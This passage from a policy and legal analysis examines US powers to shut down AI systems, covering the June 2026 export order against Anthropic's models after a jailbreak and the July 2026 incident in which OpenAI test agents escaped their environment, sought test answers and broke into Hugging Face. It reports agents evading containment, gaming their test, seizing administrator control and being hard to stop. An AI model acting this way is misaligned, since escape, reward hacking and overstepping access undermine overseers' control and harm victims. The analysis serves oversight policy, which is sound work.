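| An AI Security Review Board, from Egan and Nie | Full-time experts would investigate AI-related incidents, with the power to demand evidence, and publish what they learned | It would investigate after an attack, so it would do little to stop one in progress |
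| Formal channels between AI developers and the government, from Graham | Both sides would share warnings in real time, as critical-infrastructure industries already do | It would miss attackers who run models on their own machines |
| A higher priority for intelligence collection, from Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* | US intelligence agencies would look for foreign adversaries using AI agents | Collection inside the United States would remain limited |

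Egan and Nie modelled their board on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The old board had part-time members and could not compel anyone to give evidence. It still produced a detailed account of how Chinese hackers entered Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and Microsoft said it was adopting all the recommendations that applied to it.

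None of the three proposals clearly requires a developer to report an attack as soon as it finds one. A 2022 law requires critical-infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours, but it would probably not cover Anthropic when a customer used Claude to attack somebody else. The victim might have to report the incident without knowing that AI was involved.

Graham's plan would help most with an attack in progress, because the developer can supply details that no victim has. The intelligence proposal would matter more as attackers moved to models that no American company monitors. It also warns about losing control of such systems, since an agent built to get past defences could acquire its own computing power and resist being shut down.

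### The law on sharing threat information

For now, federal law mostly encourages companies to share threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange it with the government and each other, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes this as voluntary. Companies that follow the act's rules get some protection from lawsuits. The act also exempts what they share from public-records requests and limits the loss of legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* mentions safeguards on how regulators may use the information.

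An AI developer has good reason to want this protection, because reporting such an attack to the government means admitting that its product helped the hackers. The act is meant to cover information like the addresses and technical traces that Anthropic collected. It is less clear how much of a customer's conversation with a model a developer could share under the same protection.

The act expired on 30 September 2025, probably days after Anthropic finished its ten-day investigation. Congress restored it on 12 November, the day before Anthropic published its report. Information that companies shared in between may have lacked the act's protection, although Computer Weekly found that the lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing.

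Congress has since renewed the act only for short periods. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland-security committee, would not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 by adding them to the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal.

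The act's current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). If the act lapsed again, a developer that found its model attacking a hospital would probably still call the FBI, but its lawyers might take longer to approve sending the detailed records that investigators needed next.

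## The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models

Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts in 2025 on its own initiative. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to cut foreigners off from its two most powerful models, and the company switched both off for everyone within hours. Officials feared that people would misuse the models for hacking; neither model had gone rogue. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

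### The executive order and the letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. One clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models.

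The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part in the framework. The framework also covers models before release and gives no one the power to stop a model that is already running.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, to the public. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

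Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. Its other models stayed online.

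### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he did not explain what had created the risk. Sacks was more specific, saying the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) rejected that description. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that if the government recalled models for flaws this small, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

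Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including older and much weaker ones, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government does not appear to have published its own technical account.

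Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and named CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials considered even a small remaining risk too high, but they leave it unclear what would have counted as safe enough.

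Anthropic and the government had already clashed earlier in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A developer that suspects retaliation has more reason to contest an order, and in a real emergency that could delay the response by hours.

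On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that controls remained for everyone else. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

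In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

### How an export letter can take a hosted model offline

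Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and no customer received a copy. The order worked through a chain of legal steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence for exporting sensitive technology.
2. Commerce can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes that requirement immediately and in private. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
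3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
4. Commerce treated giving a foreigner access to the model over the internet as a release of the technology.
5. A company that can't tell its foreign users from its American ones has to stop serving all of them.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries.

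The fourth step is the weakest. The department's export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The remote-access bill that the House passed in January would give the bureau the power to regulate such use, which suggests that many members of Congress thought the bureau lacked it.

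An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, adds a comparison with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write. It excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can "distil" a model by training their own models on its answers. The essay doubts that this reply would succeed, because it considers distillation a similar kind of laborious copying.

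Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer explaining how to build a hacking tool might qualify. The user plainly receives that answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

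The order's reach is also hard to justify, because it applied to every foreigner, including Canadians, while the military-intelligence rule names particular countries. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, and no court appears to have settled the question.

Control over the weights themselves would have a much stronger legal basis, since whoever receives them has the whole model. In an emergency, though, the legal doubts about controlling access might not matter at first. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and the lawsuit came eleven days later.

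### Licensing in practice

The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

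*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. In a longer article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He says a developer that has watched Anthropic lose two products overnight will treat a request as an instruction. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy, which could let a president favour one company or political party without anyone finding out.

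The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing, so the criticism doesn't come only from the administration's political opponents.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. Kessler described it as the current approach to new models and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the framework. That remark supports Conner's case better than anything in the executive order. Kessler added that an "is informed" letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

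This speed would be valuable against a rogue AI system. Commerce could act without a judge's approval, a public rule or agreement among departments. This also makes mistakes more likely, because nobody outside the department has to check its evidence first.

### Three older emergency powers

The US government has other laws it might use to order a company to stop an AI system. Congress wrote all of them before commercial cloud computing existed.

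| Law | Trigger | Who signs | Previous use | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | A national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | The president declares the emergency; usually Treasury or Commerce issues the detailed orders | Never against an AI model, apparently; in 2020 against the apps TikTok and WeChat | There may be no foreign threat or foreign property |
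| Defense Production Act, 1950 | A judgement that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence | The president, or a department head with delegated power | Never to shut down an AI model, apparently; in 2020 to obtain ventilators | Its main powers are for getting things produced and delivered |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act, 1934 | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | The president | Never against a data centre, apparently; in the Second World War over radio and wire communications | A data centre may not be a "facility or station for wire communication" |

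IEEPA lets the president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It would work well against the foreign front company in the water-utility attack, because the president could forbid American cloud providers to serve the company. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The act also lets officials block property while they investigate, which would help if they suspected a foreign owner but couldn't yet prove it. It would be of little use against the Ohio company's agent, because the account, the servers and the threat are all American.

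The act also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films, from most controls. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too, and Legion made this argument about Fable. The argument would be less persuasive for a model sending commands to a water utility's control system, because those commands don't inform anyone. The Harvard Law Review essay calls IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

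Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company put federal orders ahead of other customers' orders and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an attack on a water utility could qualify. Government lawyers might try ordering a cloud provider to hand over the exact computing capacity a rogue system was using, which would push the system off those machines. A court could well see this as a disguised shutdown order. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers.

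The act's power to demand information may be more useful. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI, since revoked, to make developers report on their most powerful models. The government could also use it to get details from a developer that was slow to explain an incident, though that wouldn't stop the system.

Under Section 706, the president can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency or "state of public peril", but must proclaim a war or threat of war to act on wired communications. Data centres connect to the internet mainly through cables, so the stricter test would probably apply. An attack by an AI system acting for nobody would not obviously meet that test. The president could make a stronger case if a foreign state were directing the attack.

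Section 706 allows the president to close a facility or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. Closing a whole data centre to stop one account would also cut off every hospital and bank that rented machines there. The provider can suspend the account alone, so using section 706 makes sense only if the provider refuses or has lost control of its equipment. Even then, officials would have to persuade a court that the section covers computers that process data as well as the lines that carry it.

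### If the company could not obey

The Commerce Department only sent a letter in June. Anthropic's engineers took the models offline, which they could do because the company held the weights and still controlled the servers. If a model had copied itself to machines that Anthropic couldn't reach, the company could have obeyed the order completely and the copy would have kept running.

The same problem arises with models whose weights are public, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right points. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says that some Chinese open-weight models have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos and can run without a rented cloud server. New federal rules for open-weight models would also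 face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the government little room to regulate them.

An export order is also poorly suited to stopping a rogue system that the developer can still switch off. It restricts only foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If developers start checking nationality, the same order would leave a model running for its American customers, who could include the Ohio company whose agent is attacking the water utility. A rogue model inside a laboratory might have no foreign users for the order to cut off.

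The June letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If a system went rogue, those researchers might be the ones who know how to stop it, so Commerce would need to exempt them from the start.

An order to the developer also requires someone to know which system to stop. In July, OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

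## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

For about a week in July 2026, nobody knew whose AI system had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI had not noticed that they had got out. The incident at first resembled the version of the water-utility attack in which nobody can find an owner, and later the version in which the owner is an Ohio software company whose staff answer the phone.

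### Seventeen days in July

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on two of its models to measure how well they could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the activity, was a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report.

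| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system broke in, and that it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data |
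| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but staff see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, the two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |

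*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The agents still ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for the site, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. They also got into four accounts on four other online services. A Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations.

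Hugging Face had locked the agents out before it announced the breach, but only OpenAI could turn them off. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests set off the alarm by continuing to extend their control over the company's research systems. OpenAI fully shut down the main model twelve days after the break-in ended. It had stopped most work with related models by 23 July, but found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

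OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking the same test, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test. On 5 July, responders took an internal system offline after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the hijackings to the July break-in, but accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

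### What the agencies are known to have done

The FBI apparently heard about the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* adds that Hugging Face itself had contacted the FBI. But on 29 July Forlini still could not establish when, or even whether, the company had done so.

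The FBI declined to comment to Forlini and to Fox Business (*OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). No public account shows what the FBI did with the report, whether it sought a warrant or whether it contacted OpenAI. The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing stolen passwords and keys, and neither has credited the FBI with helping.

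The public record appears to contain nothing about what CISA, the NSA or Cyber Command did during those weeks. Nobody has said that Hugging Face or OpenAI told the agencies about the break-in, or that the agencies offered or refused help. OpenAI's account of its initial response names the affected companies, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups that reviewed the models' behaviour, but no government agency. The agencies may have worked in secret, as they may have done during the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude accounts, but Hugging Face and OpenAI took all the publicly known steps that stopped the agents.

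The government had some influence over OpenAI at the time. The company was seeking official approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to press for a fast release. Officials could have made approval depend on shutting down the research model, but nothing public suggests they did. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June could only have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the research model, because it had no customers.

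### Who would have led before anyone knew the owner?

Between 16 and 20 July, officials would have been dealing with an AI intruder of unknown origin. Hugging Face's announcement described the attacker's software but said the model was "still not known", as the software developer Simon Willison noted.

Under PPD-41, the FBI would have led the investigation and CISA would have offered help with repairs. A judge could have found probable cause even though AI agents had carried out the break-in, because investigators could reasonably have suspected that a person had sent them. The FBI could then have asked for records from each service the agents had passed through.

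The NSA would have had trouble justifying surveillance of an American server without evidence of a foreign operator. Cyber Command would have had no foreign server to target. Both could have advised the FBI on whether the methods resembled those of known foreign hackers. That comparison could have misled all three agencies, because China would have been a natural suspect after the 2025 campaign.

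Investigators could have traced the agents to OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it isn't clear when anyone recognised its importance. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. Only a handful of companies had models that good, so the FBI could have phoned all of them in a morning and asked them to check their logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, three days before either realised that they were investigating the same agents.

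A phone call would have worked only if OpenAI knew what to look for. According to two people cited in a Reuters investigation that CTech republished, OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many victims do, OpenAI might have responded to the alarm of 19 July by cleaning up its own systems, and learned only much later that its agent had attacked another company.

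Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models in its investigation, but their safeguards against hacking blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same kind of safeguards could block FBI investigators during an emergency unless they had arranged special access beforehand.

### Level 2, and what would have raised it

The government has not published a severity rating for the incident. The incident was probably a level 2 on PPD-41's scale, which means that harm to national security, public confidence or the other interests the scale lists was possible but not likely.

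On 16 July officials would have known that an unidentified system had reached internal databases and service credentials, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported. That rules out level 0. Level 1 would have been hard to defend while nobody knew who had the stolen credentials or what they wanted. Level 3 would also have been hard to justify, because Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, no essential service had failed, and there was no sign of damage to the wider economy. After 21 July, when the owner was known and cooperating, level 1 would have been reasonable.

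OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", but the scale rates incidents only by their consequences, so the novelty of the break-in and the loss of control over the agents do not affect the rating. An official who wanted a higher rating would have had to argue that news of AI systems attacking companies by themselves was likely to do demonstrable harm to public confidence. That argument looks weak, because most Americans could not have noticed the break-in.

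Small changes to the facts would have made a large difference:

- **Tampered downloads.** Other developers download models and data from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered popular files, the damage could have spread the way the infected SolarWinds updates did, which would probably have justified level 3.
- **A government network.** Former officials and security experts thought that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into federal networks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*.
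- **An essential service.** An agent that stopped a hospital or a water utility from working could have taken the incident to level 4, or to level 5 if lives were in immediate danger.
- **A foreign state.** Evidence that a government had directed the agents would have raised the likely harm to national security, even if they had stolen exactly the same files.

The second of these has since happened abroad. In late September, OpenAI said that its models had accessed Australian government systems. The American scale includes harm to foreign relations, so an intrusion by an American company's agent into an ally's network could count as significant even if it damaged nothing in the United States.

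At level 3, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies could have formed a joint team with Hugging Face and asked other companies to join. OpenAI might then have compared evidence with Hugging Face sooner. At level 2, that comparison depended on the companies' initiative.

### A break-in without an offender

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by the same methods, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Justice Department policy, which Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove two things about the defendant's state of mind:

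1. The defendant accessed the computer knowingly or intentionally.
2. At the time, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

It is hard to find anyone in the July case who meets both conditions. The agents broke in, but the law doesn't treat software as a person it can punish. The staff who started the test meant the agents to attack practice targets in an isolated environment and didn't know the agents had reached Hugging Face. Charging OpenAI raises the same problem, because a company's criminal guilt usually depends on what its people did and knew.

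Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the act in its current form to address these incidents. He also doubted that changing the law would help much, because he thought such laws should apply equally to all technologies.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would turn them into a criminal indictment with a confession in it. The substitution shows how serious the agents' actions were. But it also adds the knowledge missing from the prosecution's case, because an employee would have known that the access was unauthorised. Prosecutors would need some reason to treat what a model "knew" as its developer's knowledge, and the act doesn't provide one.

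Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, makes the more practical argument that the first developer whose agents got out could say it had no idea they would behave like this, but no developer can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. OpenAI's missed alarms in June and July lend this some support. However, knowing that an agent might break into something is different from knowing that it is in Hugging Face's servers without permission. A court might call a developer that took the risk reckless, but the act's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires someone to have broken in intentionally.

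Kajunju's argument would be much stronger if someone had already warned the developer. Suppose the FBI tells a company that its agent is inside a victim's network, and the company leaves the agent running. Its managers would then know the facts that make the access unauthorised, and would find it harder to call further intrusions accidental. Besides speeding up the shutdown, the warning might therefore help prosecutors show the knowledge they need for a charge. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

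Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone. Other people Johnson interviewed preferred civil lawsuits, state regulators or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which protects consumers, could treat an agent's hacking as an unfair or deceptive business practice. These three routes could avoid having to prove criminal intent. They would all be too slow to stop an attack in progress, though the threat of a large fine might make developers watch their tests more closely.

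### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Hugging Face was the first well-known victim of several. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had escaped test environments during the summer and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. If so, the public never learned of most of them, and the government may not have either.

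Several security specialists think well-known precautions can deal with the problem (Johnson 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Matt Hartman, formerly a senior CISA official, said companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for abnormal behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but complained that people were using them as an excuse to predict disaster.

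Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents could build a botnet and take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that Amodei had not explained how such a botnet would break in, survive or escape the police.

The July timeline is good evidence for the specialists' view. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but the response was inadequate. Hugging Face, a far smaller company, detected and removed the agents. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests closed after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing, the break-in might not have happened.

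But a government can't count on every company taking precautions that one of the world's best-funded laboratories failed to take. The agents are also improving, and there are more of them to watch. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which tests AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much activity for people to read.

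Matt Tait, a former employee of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that there is no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, found only in data centres. This is a good reason to think a rogue model could not hide on home computers, but it is less reassuring about cloud providers, which rent out machines in data centres. In July, the models apparently stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled and sent only commands outside, so OpenAI could still stop them.

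### The guidance of October 2026

The government's main written response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, houses the AI testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name. The document mainly addresses companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It calls such systems "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

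The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that get round its operator's limits. If an attacker has tricked or secretly altered the model, its actions count as instructed. The definition would therefore cover the Ohio company's agent in the water-utility attack, but not the foreign state's. The definition also covers harm outside computer networks, such as an agent moving money or operating machinery without permission. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

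Ordinary security rules focus on the computer under attack, while the new definition focuses on the AI system that causes the incident. The July intrusion was both kinds of incident, with Hugging Face responsible for the first kind and OpenAI for the second.

The parts on response and reporting ask companies to:

- agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, and practise their response;
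- open a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour;
- collect and keep evidence;
- shut down the unwanted activity;
- check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents;
- coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public.

Johnson's report on the guidance adds that once senior executives know the risks, they should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Several of these steps would have helped in July. A reporting channel would have given Hugging Face or the FBI someone to call, and a serious check before restarting might have kept the tests closed on 7 July. If an agent attacked a water utility, the company would need to cut the agent's network connection at once and collect most of the evidence afterwards.

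The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that tells nobody about an incident breaks no rule by ignoring it. Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The July case supports this objection, because Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only after OpenAI searched its own systems and contacted it. The guidance leaves a common severity score for control incidents to future work, so a company may not know when a problem in its laboratory has become a matter for the government. The FBI did not co-author the guidance, although PPD-41 makes it the lead investigator.

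CISA has been more active when people use AI agents as weapons. It reported in a 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI-driven hacking tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that the attackers used familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. It recommended ordinary defences such as installing updates promptly and strengthening logins.

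A day later, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant partly to make intrusions easier to report (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). A victim like Hugging Face might therefore reach the FBI sooner. But the FBI wouldn't learn from the programme which laboratory had lost control of an agent.

### Congress and the European Commission

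Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). On 2 December, the House Oversight Committee heard from technology and security experts about the summer's incidents. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether the government lacks powers or has failed to use the ones it has.

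Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Representative Maxwell Frost said that companies that can build such models must also secure the systems that run them, and can't excuse themselves by calling the models too strong to control. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wanted Congress to require companies to test models for dangerous hacking ability before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators access.

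Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing law falls short, and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a law that might apply. He also worried that a rule that takes two or three years to write would be out of date when it took effect. That worry is reasonable, since the models in the July tests were already months old by the hearing. But the obstacle to applying the act is its intent requirement, not neglect by officials.

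Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, made a better case for existing law. He traced the incidents to human decisions, since people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords, set the goals and supervised the runs. He said the law can require those people to take reasonable care, and the FTC could be more aggressive. A standard of reasonable care doesn't require proof of a guilty mind, and it would fit OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July much better than a hacking charge. OpenAI would not have learned of the break-in any sooner under that standard, but Plummer's reporting rule might at least have brought the June and early July alarms to officials' attention.

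European regulators may act first. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Since August, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. OpenAI never put the model used in the July break-in on the market, so restricting market access would not have directly affected it.

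## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals for shutdown orders

No US official has clear power to order an American company to switch off an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

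Lieu's draft, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in, which helps explain why it fits the July case badly. The introduced version, H.R. 9917, appears to be much the same. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary of H.R. 9917, gives the same fines, deadlines and thresholds as the draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the same exception for testing.

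Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* says CISA would decide which incidents the law covers, as well as which companies and models. The draft, however, defines the incidents itself and leaves only the companies and models to CISA. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the draft's incident thresholds as part of the proposed bill, so Roll Call's description is probably imprecise.

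### Which companies and models the bill covers

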